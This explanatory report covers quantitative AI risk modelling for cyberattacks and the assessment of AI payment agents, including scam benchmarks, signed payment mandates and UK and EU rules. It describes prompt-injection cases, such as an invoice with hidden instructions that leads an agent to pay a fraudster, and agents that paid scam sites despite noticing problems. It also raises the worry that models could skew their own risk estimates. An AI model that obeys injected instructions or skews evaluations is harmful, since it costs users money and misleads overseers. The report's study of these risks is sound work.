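Step 6 is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each factor from one expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times for every expert. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the experts are. Murray and colleagues aim to use it to support claims such as "we are 90% confident that expected yearly damage will exceed $1 billion if a model passes a certain score."

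How finely to divide an attack is a matter of judgement. Narrow steps are easier to match to a benchmark, and they reveal bottlenecks. But a list of specific routes into a network will leave some out, whereas an expert who estimates whether a spy agency will get in at all can draw on a general sense of all the routes. Experts may also imagine different methods for the same narrow step, so their combined answers may not describe any attack that could really happen.

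Murray and colleagues tested their review process by secretly changing three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert. The expert objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer and shows only that an expert can spot a wrong baseline figure in a familiar field. Estimates of what future AI will change are much harder to check.

### Nine cyberattack scenarios

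In December 2025 the same group published its first full application of the method, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). The paper models nine kinds of attack, ranging from phishing (deceptive messages) by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They include ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up a victim's files and demand payment, and sabotage of critical infrastructure. The paper divides the attacks into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 "tactics", such as getting into a network or stealing passwords.

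The study used two benchmarks as indicators. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The study compared the baseline with two levels of AI capability, the "state of the art" and a "saturated" level at which a model can reliably do every task in both benchmarks.

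The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts made estimates for only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small businesses. That scenario alone required about 50 estimates from each person, each with a range and a rationale, followed by a second round. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers simulated experts by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 five professional profiles and asking for estimates from the point of view of each. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

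State-of-the-art AI raised expected harm above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest relative increase for phishing by amateurs. None of the four factors consistently mattered most, and AI didn't consistently help either weak or strong attackers more. Estimated total risk was significantly higher still at the saturated level.

The seven-in-nine result can't show what share of all cyberattacks AI makes worse, because the researchers kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. Neither benchmark tests a model's ability to deceive people, so the phishing estimate depends on guesses about how skill at hacking puzzles relates to skill at writing emails.

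The two exceptions were ransomware attacks on large companies and espionage by states, where the estimated risk fell. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall came from how they expressed uncertainty. Suppose 95% of attacks cost $1 million and 5% cost $50 million, for an average of $3.45 million. An estimator who gives a narrow range around $1 million lowers the average by more than two-thirds, even with no reason to think attacks will do less damage. The simulated experts often narrowed their ranges like this, so the lower estimates are poor evidence that AI makes those attacks less dangerous.

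#### Human and simulated experts

Human and simulated experts can be compared only on the ransomware scenario for small businesses. The human experts expected much larger increases in total risk than the simulated experts did, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. The simulated estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but those of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower.

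Three of the four factors are quantities, so moderate disagreements about them multiply. If the simulated experts estimated each quantity at 54% below the human experts' figure, their total would be about a tenth of the human total, even if both groups agreed on the chance of success. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated results may be too low throughout. If the gap were similar in the other eight scenarios, the published figures for those scenarios would be far below what human experts would have estimated.

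But the human experts aren't necessarily right. One gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, which they had apparently overlooked, and another gave the same answer for every benchmark task, however hard. The simulated experts erred differently, sometimes predicting less uplift from a model that could do a harder task, although the researchers had told them that this model could do all the easier tasks too. Using a language model to estimate the danger of language models is also somewhat circular, and Jackson and colleagues worry that more capable models might recognise what the estimates are for and skew them.

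#### What the estimates leave out

The study's "state of the art" dates from October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed 55% of the tasks in Cybench and a version of OpenAI's Codex that used the o3 model had completed 12.5% of those in BountyBench. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the saturated estimates may now be more relevant. For sabotage of large infrastructure, for example, the simulated experts reasoned that AI couldn't yet give meaningful help with sophisticated exploits, but that was before OpenAI's test models broke into Hugging Face.

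All the estimates assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI model and that defenders don't improve their defences in response. Both assumptions push the estimates up. The researchers make the first assumption because people can still get around the safeguards on leading models, and they suggest adding a factor for access once safeguards improve. The estimates also leave out some risk, because the nine scenarios cover only part of cybercrime and entirely new kinds of attack have no baseline to multiply. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage and consider comparisons more useful, such as which step of an attack AI helps with most.

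### A network built around a threshold

SaferAI starts from particular attacks and works towards an estimate of total risk. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) instead start from a level of risk that society would not accept and ask what would have to be true for an AI model to cross it. To answer this, they propose using a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect variables that influence one another, such as a model's autonomy, attackers' skill and the strength of defences. Each variable has a set of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it. The final variable might be the risk itself, rated low, medium, high or intolerable. SaferAI also uses Bayesian networks, but mainly to combine the steps of a given attack.

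A network is useful because new evidence about one variable updates the estimates for all the others. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model can write malicious software that evades detection. An attack succeeds 20% of the time if the model has this ability and 5% of the time if it doesn't, so the overall chance of success is 9.5%. A team of testers then reports that the model has the ability. Such teams report the ability 90% of the time when a model has it and 20% of the time when it doesn't. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the model has the ability rises to 66%, and the chance that an attack succeeds rises to 14.9%. If the developer had set its limit at 12%, this result would have pushed the estimate over the limit.

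Analysts can also use the same network to infer causes from outcomes. If the analyst had no test result but learnt that an attack had succeeded, the chance that the model has the ability would rise from 30% to 63%. Analysts can also change one variable at a time to see which ability, if it suddenly improved, would bring the threshold closest, or which defence would reduce the risk most.

Where data are scarce, Jackson and colleagues would start by treating expert opinion as a small set of observations. For example, an analyst might count an expert's estimate of 30% as equal to 20 observed attacks, six of them successful. If 30 real attacks then produce 15 successes, the combined estimate is 21 out of 50, or 42%. The expert's estimate matters less as real cases accumulate. Researchers already use such networks for ship collisions, chains of accidents in chemical plants and other events too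 rare for ordinary statistics.

Jackson and colleagues compare this with the older methods, saying that fault trees are too static for systems that keep changing and that Monte Carlo simulations usually need historical data. But the approaches can overlap. SaferAI puts fault trees inside a Bayesian network and runs Monte Carlo simulations on expert estimates.

Networks also have drawbacks. A variable that depends on ten yes-or-no variables needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination. A standard network can't contain loops, so it can't directly show attackers and defenders reacting to each other. It also goes out of date unless someone keeps supplying evidence and revising the diagram.

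The mathematics can't determine where the threshold should be, either. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. AI has no agreed figure, and Jackson and colleagues think it is for society to choose one. They add that most people at risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks haven't chosen that risk and have little influence over the companies that create it.

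### Dependence, missing data and validation

The most serious mathematical difficulty for all these methods is that the steps of an attack are rarely independent. In the five-step example, each step has an average success rate of 50%, and multiplying the averages gives a 3.1% chance of completing all five. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each step 90% of the time, while the other half are unskilled and succeed 10% of the time. Each step taken alone still has an average success rate of 50%, but the chance of completing all five is about 29.5%, more than nine times as high, with nearly all the successes coming from the skilled half.

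SaferAI reduces this problem by asking experts how likely each step is to succeed if the previous one has. In this example, the right answer for the second step is 82%, because most of those who passed the first are skilled. An expert who overlooks this condition and answers 50% will make the attack seem much less likely than it is.

AI adds another source of dependence. A model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it, so several steps become easier together. The number of possible links also grows quickly, from 10 pairs with five factors to 45 with ten. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models treat the factors as independent, although this is rarely justified. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their model omits one such link, between the number of attackers and the chance of success, even though more people would presumably attack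 if attacks worked more often.

Data for the individual factors are also scarce. Criminals don't publish their failures, and companies often hide successful attacks to protect their reputations. Firms that sell security products have a reason to exaggerate threats. Databases of software flaws usually don't record whether an attacker used AI, even when other sources confirm it. As in the biology trials, the baseline is getting harder to measure, because crime figures will increasingly include attacks that used AI.

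Validating these models may be the hardest problem. An insurer can check a flood model against records of floods, but nobody has records of the AI catastrophes these models are supposed to help prevent, and waiting for such records would defeat the purpose. The experts at the workshop didn't resolve this, but they identified some partial checks.

One check is to vary the inputs. If doubling an uncertain figure hardly changes the result, an error in it matters little, but if doubling it changes the result a lot, the figure is worth investigating. A model with stable results can still be wrong, because its diagram may leave out the most important pathway to harm.

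Another approach is to test single steps by experiment. In the laboratory trial of biology novices, both groups did far worse than its designers had planned for, and the expected advantage from AI didn't appear. A risk model that used the planning figures would have been badly wrong about both the baseline and the uplift. These trials can't check the other factors, such as the number of attackers.

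A third check is whether a model would have predicted past events. In early 2025, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and demand ransoms. Jackson and colleagues suggest giving a network only the data available before such a campaign and comparing its forecast with the outcome. This test is weak if the network's designers already knew about the campaign. Forecasts published in advance would be more convincing, at least for cybercrime, which is common enough that researchers could check the forecasts within a year or two.

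### Do the numbers give false precision?

A critic could object that the product of several guesses is still a guess. The $18.6 million in the extortion example looks like a measurement, but every figure behind it is invented. Real estimates have a milder form of this problem. If each of the four factors is twice as high as it should be, the total is 16 times too high. Independent errors partly cancel out, but if each estimate is typically too high or too low by a factor of two, the total will still typically be off by a factor of about four.

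People who build these models share the concern. The workshop paper warns that where data are poor, a more detailed model may give a "false sense of accuracy" because its results depend heavily on assumptions with little support. SaferAI's method, the Bayesian network proposal and the framework with broad bands each have a lead author who also co-wrote that paper.

Published ranges don't fully answer the objection. In SaferAI's method, the ranges show how unsure experts are about an average, not how much the damage varies between attacks. A rare attack that costs billions can therefore have too little weight in the result. The ranges also leave out the possibility that the diagram itself is wrong.

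Murray and colleagues reply that numbers show where experts disagree. Two experts might both say that AI "significantly" increases the risk of ransomware, but one may mean that twice as many groups will attack, while the other means that each attack is twice as likely to succeed. The first view favours more policing and the second favours better defences. Numerical predictions are also easier to test than a prediction of "significant" harm, which is compatible with almost any result. If a model predicts that damage will rise tenfold and yearly crime figures barely change, something in the model needs correcting.

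The cyber study gives this reply some support. Most of the disagreement between human and simulated experts, and much of the disagreement among the humans, was over quantities such as the number of attackers. Some of this is to be expected, because a count of attackers has no upper limit, unlike a probability. Even so, better information about how many people attack, and how often, could narrow the estimates considerably.

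A decision made without numbers still relies on guesswork. A developer who restricts a model after it passes a hacking test has assumed that people would misuse the ability and that existing defences wouldn't stop them, while one who releases the model has assumed the opposite. Nobody can examine these assumptions unless the developer writes them down.

Some decisions need more precise estimates than others. Jackson and colleagues recommend using several models with different assumptions, as climate scientists do. Two models might give very different estimates of yearly damage, yet the same defence out of three might prevent the most damage in both. In the extortion example, a defence that halves the chance of success at any one step halves the expected damage, whether a successful attack causes $10,000 or $1 million in damage, so analysts can rank defences without knowing that figure.

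They can't decide in the same way whether a defence is worth buying. A defence that costs $2 million a year pays for itself if it halves an expected loss of $18.6 million, but not if a bottleneck has already reduced that loss to $371,000. A legal limit on risk also requires an estimate of the total that is reliable enough to show which side of the limit a system is on. When human and simulated experts' estimates differ by a factor of ten for a single, fairly familiar kind of attack, the answer would be clear only for systems far above or far below the limit.

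## Assessing AI agents that can make payments

Payment agents are easier to assess than ransomware attacks because the loss from a wrong payment can be measured in money, banks keep records of disputes, and researchers can repeat the dangerous step thousands of times with pretend money. Agents also already make many payments. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), reports that Alipay's payment system for agents processed 120 million transactions in one week of February 2026.

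### From the ability to pay to a loss

Even if the household's agent can complete any checkout, several things have to happen before that ability causes a lasting financial loss, and an assessment needs separate evidence for each. Somebody has to connect the agent to an account and let it spend. The agent then has to send a payment it shouldn't, because it made a mistake, encountered hostile content or was working for a dishonest user. The checks have to miss that payment, and nobody can recover the money.

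| Step | Evidence an assessor needs |
|---|---|
| The agent has access to money | Every card, account and saved login it can reach, including those it reaches through other services |
| It has authority to spend | The limits per purchase and per month, the sellers it may pay, and the payments that need approval |
| It has chances to make a mistake | Error rates on ordinary errands, with the same model, tools and instructions as in the product |
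| An outsider or a dishonest user exploits it | How much of what it reads comes from strangers, how often skilled testers can deceive it, and a record of what the user asked for |
| It sends a wrong payment | The payment record, compared with the user's request |
| The checks fail | The share of wrong payments that the confirmation step and the bank's fraud filter stop in realistic tests |
| Nobody recovers the money | How long the payment stays reversible, who owes a refund, and how often past victims got one |

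A skilled agent can still make mistakes. Mills warns that an agent with poor information about its user's goals will "pursue the wrong objective competently". If an agent books the wrong flight quickly and smoothly, the user has less time to notice the mistake.

A dishonest customer who tells an agent to buy a phone and later denies having done so puts the shop and the bank at risk. The assessor therefore needs a record of the instruction that the customer can't alter afterwards.

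To judge whether a payment was wrong, the assessor should look at where the money went, regardless of what the agent wrote about it. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a set of prompt-injection tests in a mock online shop, defines a successful attack by the agent's actions and the final state of the shop. The assessor should also repeat each test, because the same prompt can produce different outputs, as Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) point out in *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*. One run without a wrong payment is therefore weak evidence that the agent won't make one. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) published their note, but the views are the authors' own.

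### Singapore's framework for AI agents

Two researchers at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, and a university colleague have proposed a more systematic way to list what can go wrong, called the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025, *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*). They use "capability" to mean what a system can do by itself with the tools it has, so connecting a payment card to an agent gives it a new capability. One of their 13 capabilities is "business transactions", which covers payments, reservations and other exchanges with outsiders.

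Every risk on their list needs three parts:

- An element of the system where the risk originates. This can be a component, such as the model or its memory, a feature of the design, such as permissions, or a capability.
- A failure mode. The agent itself fails, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool malfunctions.
- A hazard, which here means the resulting impact, such as a data breach or fraud.

Two of the 46 risks in the draft register come from business transactions. The agent could make a transaction outside its authorised limits, or somebody could get hold of the credentials it pays with. An organisation scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, then adds controls for the risks that score above a threshold it sets.

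In Fowler's egg order, the element is business transactions and the failure mode is agent failure, since Operator skipped its confirmation step. The hazard is harder to name because none of the nine hazard categories covers money lost by mistake, although the register's description of the risk includes unintended financial losses.

The register lists prompt injection under capabilities such as internet access, because hostile text enters through them, but the size of the loss depends on the agent's ability to make payments. Khoo and colleagues count such combinations of capabilities among the risks likely to remain after an organisation has added its controls.

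They also claim that systems with more capabilities are "inherently riskier", and there is a good argument for this. An agent that can both read strangers' emails and make payments may pay a false invoice. If it couldn't pay, it might still accept the invoice, but no money would move. If it read only its owner's instructions, it would never see the invoice. Thirteen capabilities make 78 pairs to check for such combined risks.

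Having more capabilities does not inherently make an agent riskier, because a count of capabilities leaves out the amount at stake. An agent that can search, manage files and spend from a $20 prepaid card can lose less money than one that can only make payments but draws on a $10,000 account. Some capabilities also protect the user, such as looking up a seller before paying.

Khoo and colleagues' two worked examples, both hypothetical, don't settle the matter. A research agent with three capabilities has 38 applicable risks, 10 of which need controls. A coding agent with seven capabilities has 48, 25 of which do. But the company with the coding agent also chose a lower likelihood threshold, so the extra capabilities explain only part of the difference. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge this, and that the framework has not yet been evaluated empirically.

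All else being equal, a system with more capabilities has more ways to cause harm, so counting capabilities is a reasonable way to decide which systems to examine first. But an organisation needs the scores for impact and likelihood to find out which system is riskier.

### How often agents fall for scams

In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents fall for online fraud. They rebuilt 363 scam websites from reported cases, including fake shops and investment schemes, along with 53 legitimate sites for comparison. Six agents, each using a model from a different company, then ran ordinary errands on the sites with simulated money. Wu and colleagues counted an agent as deceived if it took the final step the scam called for, such as paying a deposit, whatever it told the user afterwards.

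The agents took that step in 492 of 2,262 runs on scam sites, or about 22%. The rate ranged from 11% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 35% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On the legitimate sites, all six agents completed between 94% and 100% of their tasks, so testing only whether they could check out would not have revealed how much more often some of them fell for scams.

The type of request mattered even more. Agents went ahead with 28% of the scams that asked for a payment, but with only 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet.

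In most of these failures, the agents seem to have been able to recognise the fraud. When Wu and colleagues asked them directly whether a site was a scam, the agents identified 97% of the scam sites, including 95% of those that had deceived them. The question may have prompted the suspicion, but in 220 of the 492 failures, the agent had mentioned a problem with the site before going ahead. One agent questioned a $150 deposit to a private owner, which would not count towards the rental cost, and then paid it.

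Deceived agents that expressed a concern most often cited the user's request as their reason for continuing. Agents that stopped, by contrast, often said that the request did not authorise the website's terms. The agents therefore had the capability to spot scams but a weaker propensity to act on that capability during an errand. An assessor who tested only whether they could spot scams would probably have passed all six agents.

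Wu and colleagues added one sentence to the user's request, warning that some websites may be scams and telling the agent to check before paying. In the three agents they tried this on, the deception rate fell by 24 percentage points and completion of legitimate tasks fell by 3 points.

For a household whose agent makes 200 purchases a year, two of them on scam sites, the warning would cause about six more failed errands a year and prevent about one deception every two years. If each deception costs $400, the warning is worthwhile if a failed errand costs the household less than about $32.

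By contrast, telling the agents that the payments were real and irreversible changed the deception rate by only 1 point. This is some evidence that the agents would be just as careless with real money.

The rates could be higher in everyday use, where many frauds become apparent only when the goods never arrive. Every scam site in the test showed a sign of the fraud before the final step, and on about half of them the researchers had added it. The rates could also be lower, because some developers have stronger models than those in the test. Anthropic's entry, for example, was Haiku 5.5, not Opus 5.5. Estimating marginal risk would also require knowing whether an agent is easier to deceive than its owner, and the study had no human comparison group to show this.

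### Scams and mistakes in real use

An agent can come across hostile websites through an ordinary search. When the British shoe retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026 and its website closed, fraudsters set up copies, some of which then appeared in ChatGPT's answers to shoppers. The scam-checking service Ask Silver drew attention to them in June, according to *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI. Wu and colleagues describe a fake ALDI shop that appeared as the top sponsored result in a Google search.

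Neither account describes an agent that paid, so the two cases are evidence of exposure but not of loss. They do suggest that browser warnings matter, but Wu and colleagues cite research in which Google Safe Browsing flagged fewer than one in five phishing websites and took an average of 4.5 days to do so.

Simple mistakes by agents have also cost people money, from $31.43 for Operator's egg order to the $250,000 that a trading bot sent instead of a small tip. These few cases can't show how often agents go wrong, because calculating a rate requires the total number of payments agents make, which firms can't easily count. Mills explains that a payment from an agent reaches a UK firm without any verified identity for the agent. Some losses may therefore be counted in ordinary fraud figures with no mention of AI.

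### An illustrative calculation

All the inputs in this example are invented. A household's agent makes 200 purchases a year and meets hostile content in 1% of them. That content deceives the agent 20% of the time. The checks fail to block half of the resulting payments, and each payment that gets through costs the household $400. The expected loss is:

200 × 0.01 × 0.20 × 0.50 × $400 = $80 a year

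| Situation | Calculation | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original case | 200 × 0.01 × 0.20 × 0.50 × $400 | $80 |
| Original model, with a $50 cap and checks that stop 90% | 200 × 0.01 × 0.20 × 0.10 × $50 | $2 |
| Better model, with the original cap and checks | 200 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.50 × $400 | $20 |
| Better model and ten times the purchases | 2,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.50 × $400 | $200 |

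The $2 case uses the same easily deceived model as the original case. The cap alone would cut the loss to $10, and the better checks alone would cut it to $16. Together they cut it to $2, because the cap reduces the size of each loss and the checks reduce the number of losses.

The cap has to limit the total a fraudster can take. If it applies only to each purchase, eight payments of $50 still add up to $400. A $50 cap also prevents the household from using the agent to buy anything more expensive.

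In the last row, the household loses more than with the worse agent because it uses the better one far more. The better agent is still safer per purchase, with an expected loss of 10 cents rather than 40. Whether the household is better off depends on what the extra purchases are worth to it. Such rapid growth in use is plausible. RUSI reports that the share of searches at the department store John Lewis that came from AI agents rose from 0.3% to 2.5% in a year.

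A result from Wu and colleagues' tests could replace one of the invented inputs. If the agent fell for 28% of the hostile content instead of 20%, the original loss would rise to $112. The tests don't measure how often an agent meets a scam, because every run began on the website in question. They also don't measure how often a bank would block the payment or return the money.

### What the average hides

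Few households would lose anything close to $80. If each purchase in the original case carries the same independent risk, about 82% of households would lose nothing in a year, 16% would lose $400, and 2% would lose at least $800. A family with little in its account might be unable to pay the rent after a single $400 loss.

The 20% deception rate is also an average over all types of scam. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the DeepSeek agent fell for 6% of prize scams and 58% of investment scams. If fraudsters learn which scams work best and concentrate on those, the actual deception rate will be higher than the average.

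An average also can't show whether many people will lose money at once. Suppose a bank provides the agent to a million households. If the frauds are independent, customers will lose about $80 million every year, with little variation.

Now suppose the only danger is a flaw in the model that all the households share. Each year there is a one in five chance that a fraudster finds it and takes $400 from every household before the bank can react. The expected loss is still $80 per household and $80 million in total. But in four years out of five nobody loses anything, and in the other year customers lose $400 million.

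A household can't tell from its own account which of these situations it is in. The bank may not know either, because it has about an even chance of going three years without a loss despite the shared flaw. To detect the problem, an assessor would have to find out which customers depend on the same model and how quickly the bank could halt their payments.

Mills warns that a failure in a widely used model could spread rapidly through firms and markets. Davidovic and Tourpe describe a related problem that can arise even when every agent works as intended. If many agents use similar rules to decide when to pay, they may all pay at once, leaving banks short of cash during the day and delaying other payments.

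### How limits and confirmation work

A spending limit reduces potential losses but doesn't make the agent harder to deceive. It is most reliable when the bank or digital wallet enforces it, because it then holds even if a fraudster has complete control of the agent. A limit that appears only in the user's instructions offers less protection. Wu and colleagues found that agents sometimes treated a spending limit as approval for unexpected fees or payments to private individuals.

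Confirmation gives the user a chance to stop a wrong payment before any money moves. Its main weakness is that the user may stop checking payments carefully. In the original case, the agent tries to make a fraudulent payment about once in every 500 purchases, and a user who has correctly approved the other 499 may approve that one too.

Davidovic and Tourpe recommend human approval for high-risk or high-value payments, which would interrupt users less often. They caution that people can't be the only safeguard when many failures happen within a short time. Waiting for a person to decide can also leave a firm short of funds elsewhere.

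Davidovic and Tourpe's main proposal is to separate deciding from paying. An AI system may search, compare and propose a purchase, but systems with fixed rules authorise and execute the payment. One of the controls Khoo and colleagues recommend is nearly the same, with the agent proposing a transaction and a separate controller executing it. The separation matters most for irreversible payments, because the controls have to catch mistakes before the payment is made. Davidovic and Tourpe also want ways to halt agents quickly, though they note that attackers could target a badly designed "kill switch".

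Banks' fraud filters need to adapt as well. A filter trained on human habits may flag an agent's legitimate payment or miss one that the agent was tricked into making. The law firm Freshfields (2026) suggests that banks could consider the user's original instruction when they assess a payment. That might catch a payment that looks ordinary but doesn't match what the user asked for.

### What a signed mandate proves

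Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is a set of technical rules for recording what a user has authorised an agent to buy. Google published it in September 2025 and has since given it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops standards for secure logins. When Google handed it over, it also released version 0.2, which allows agents to pay while the user is absent.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two kinds of "mandate", which are digital documents signed so that any later change can be detected. A checkout mandate covers what the user is buying and goes to the seller. A payment mandate covers how the user will pay and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Either kind can be open or closed. An open mandate sets conditions, such as two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. A closed mandate authorises one order.

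If the user is present, they approve the final order on a trusted screen. If the user will be absent, they approve the open mandates in advance, and the agent later finds a suitable order and signs the closed mandates itself. The seller and the company that supplies the payment details then check the order against the user's conditions and should reject tickets that cost $1,200.

Mandates therefore help keep an agent within its authority and prevent anyone from changing an order after it is signed. They also make it harder for a dishonest user to deny having approved a purchase. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes them as a lasting record of consent. Such a record can show who should bear the loss, but it doesn't return any money by itself.

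Mandates can't prevent deception that happens before they are signed. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a test of prompt injection against AP2, notes that mandates protect the execution of a payment but not the reasoning that leads to it.

In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about version 0.2. They catalogued 48 threats, rated eight of them high in at least one of five set-ups, and demonstrated attacks that covered all eight. No complete public deployment was available, so they built their own test system. Their results therefore show that the attacks are possible, but not how common they would be.

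Suppose the concert agent finds a fraudulent seller offering two tickets for $900. The user's signature is genuine, the price is below the limit and the order matches the conditions. If the payment companies have accepted the seller, the mandates can pass every check even though the user never gets the tickets.

### Authorisation and refunds in the UK

Whether a victim recovers the money depends partly on the law. RUSI describes two routes to a refund in the UK. The first covers payments that the customer didn't authorise, which banks must refund promptly. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, authorisation depends on whether the payer consented. People can consent in advance, without approving every payment separately.

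The second route covers payments that a fraudster tricks someone into authorising. Since October 2024, payment firms using the UK's Faster Payments system have had to refund victims up to £85,000 within five days, according to Sakharova in *The PSR’s new fraud refund rules*. RUSI adds that the rule protects consumers, charities and very small businesses.

Payments by agents may not fit either route. RUSI imagines a very small business that uses an agent to settle routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden instructions, and the agent pays the fraudster. The bank can argue that the business authorised the payment when it gave the agent permission to settle invoices. The second route applies when a fraudster manages to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer", but here the fraudster deceived software.

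The business could reply that permission to pay invoices doesn't include permission to follow a fraudster's instructions. It could also argue that deceiving someone's agent is a way of deceiving that person. The rules don't clearly settle either point.

Who bears the loss may therefore depend on exactly what the business permitted. If it allowed payments only to existing suppliers at verified bank details, it has a strong case that a payment to a new account was unauthorised. If it let the agent choose the recipients, the bank's case is stronger. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said more generally in a speech reported by Pinsent Masons that, in law, a principal is typically responsible for an agent that operates within its remit.

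A narrow permission can thus prevent wrong payments and improve the chance of a refund. Signed mandates could provide evidence of what the user allowed. But AP2's initial version supports methods such as credit and debit cards, while support for bank transfers like the one in RUSI's example is still planned.

A refund moves a loss from one party to another. If the bank fully refunds the household in the original calculation, the household's expected loss falls from $80 to zero and the bank's rises by $80. The total expected loss may fall later, because the bank now has a reason to improve its checks. Mills expects firms will also become more cautious when liability is unclear. A firm that doesn't know who would pay for an outside agent's mistake will probably ask the customer to confirm every step, which makes the agent much less convenient.

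The companies best placed to prevent a loss don't always pay for it. Davidovic and Tourpe separately list who causes each risk and who bears its cost. When a platform connects an agent to other services without adequate access controls, for example, the losses can fall on users, payment firms and the wider payment system. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2026) concludes that UK law leaves consumers and payment firms exposed, while AI developers often escape strict liability (liability without proof of fault). Contracts may not solve this. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* warns that each company may describe itself as a mere technical intermediary.

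### The duty to avoid foreseeable harm

The FCA's Consumer Duty, which took effect in 2023, also requires UK financial firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers, and it applies before anyone loses money. Researchers have published tests in which agents went ahead with 28% of payment scams, so a bank that offers a shopping agent would struggle to argue that such a failure was unforeseeable.

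The duty doesn't require a bank to prevent every loss. A bank would be in a better position if it could show that it had tested the agent on hostile content, set suitable limits and planned how to help victims. It would also have to revisit that evidence when the model changes or customers start using the agent for larger purchases.

Mills considers the existing regulatory framework sound but recommends that the FCA clarify how it applies to agents. The FCA should consider minimum conditions for agents that act for consumers, including valid instructions, a link to a verified identity, and mandates with a clear scope, limits and a way to revoke them. Firms would also need standards for showing what an agent did and whether their controls worked. The UK has no registry of companies that operate AI agents and no standard way for consumers to delegate a wide range of financial decisions to an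 agent.

Mills would develop these standards through Open Finance, the FCA's programme for sharing financial data with the customer's consent, but AI agents may spread faster than the programme develops. The FCA's board and executive will decide which of these recommendations to adopt.

The Consumer Duty is also limited to firms that the FCA regulates. Mills warns that general-purpose AI tools could influence financial decisions without clear oversight. About 26% of UK adults trust tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, and few realise that the formal routes to compensation won't apply. If one of these tools sends a customer to a fraudulent shop, the customer's bank may have a duty to foresee the harm while the tool's developer does not.

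## What current laws and company policies respond to

The developer of a general-purpose chatbot may fall outside the Consumer Duty, but laws written for AI can still apply to it, depending on what triggers them. Some rules apply once a model has a certain capability or crosses a threshold on a proxy for capability, such as the computing power used to train it. Others depend on an estimate of risk or apply only after harm has occurred.

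The evidence an assessor needs depends on what triggers the rule. Training records can establish how much computing power a developer used. Showing that a system has a capability requires tests, and estimating risk also requires evidence about users, attackers and defences. Showing harm requires a record of what happened and evidence that the AI system contributed to it. Many rules use one trigger to decide which developers are covered and another to decide what those developers must do.

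### Models and uses under the EU AI Act

The AI Act reserves its strictest oversight of general-purpose models for those with "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be "specific to" these capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the products and companies that build on the models. The market impact can come from the models' reach or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society.

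Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies a model as having "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, without requiring an estimate of the risk it poses. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, so what it has to do depends on those risks.

Comparing a model with the most advanced ones takes many tests, so Article 51 of the Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for every token of training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters would therefore take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations with 15 trillion tokens, just below the threshold, and 1.2 × 10²⁵ with 20 trillion, which is above it.

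Before training begins, a developer can calculate how much computing power it will use. But computing power is only a rough guide to ability, and it doesn't reflect the tools that people add later. The threshold is also fixed while the best models keep improving, so a model can exceed it and still be far less capable than the best ones.

The Act allows for its threshold being wrong in either direction. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that, exceptionally, the model presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, but the developer has to supply the evidence. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as presenting systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. One criterion is reach, and the Act presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in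 the EU have access to the model.

For AI systems with particular purposes, duties under the EU AI Act depend mainly on how the system is used. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants and assessing creditworthiness. Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use if it "does not pose a significant risk of harm" to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it does not materially influence a decision. The duties for listed uses apply from December 2027.

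A developer doesn't have to calculate a probability to claim this exemption. It has to show that the system is meant for at least one of four limited jobs:

- Performing a narrow procedural task.
- Improving the result of work that a person has already completed.
- Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews it.
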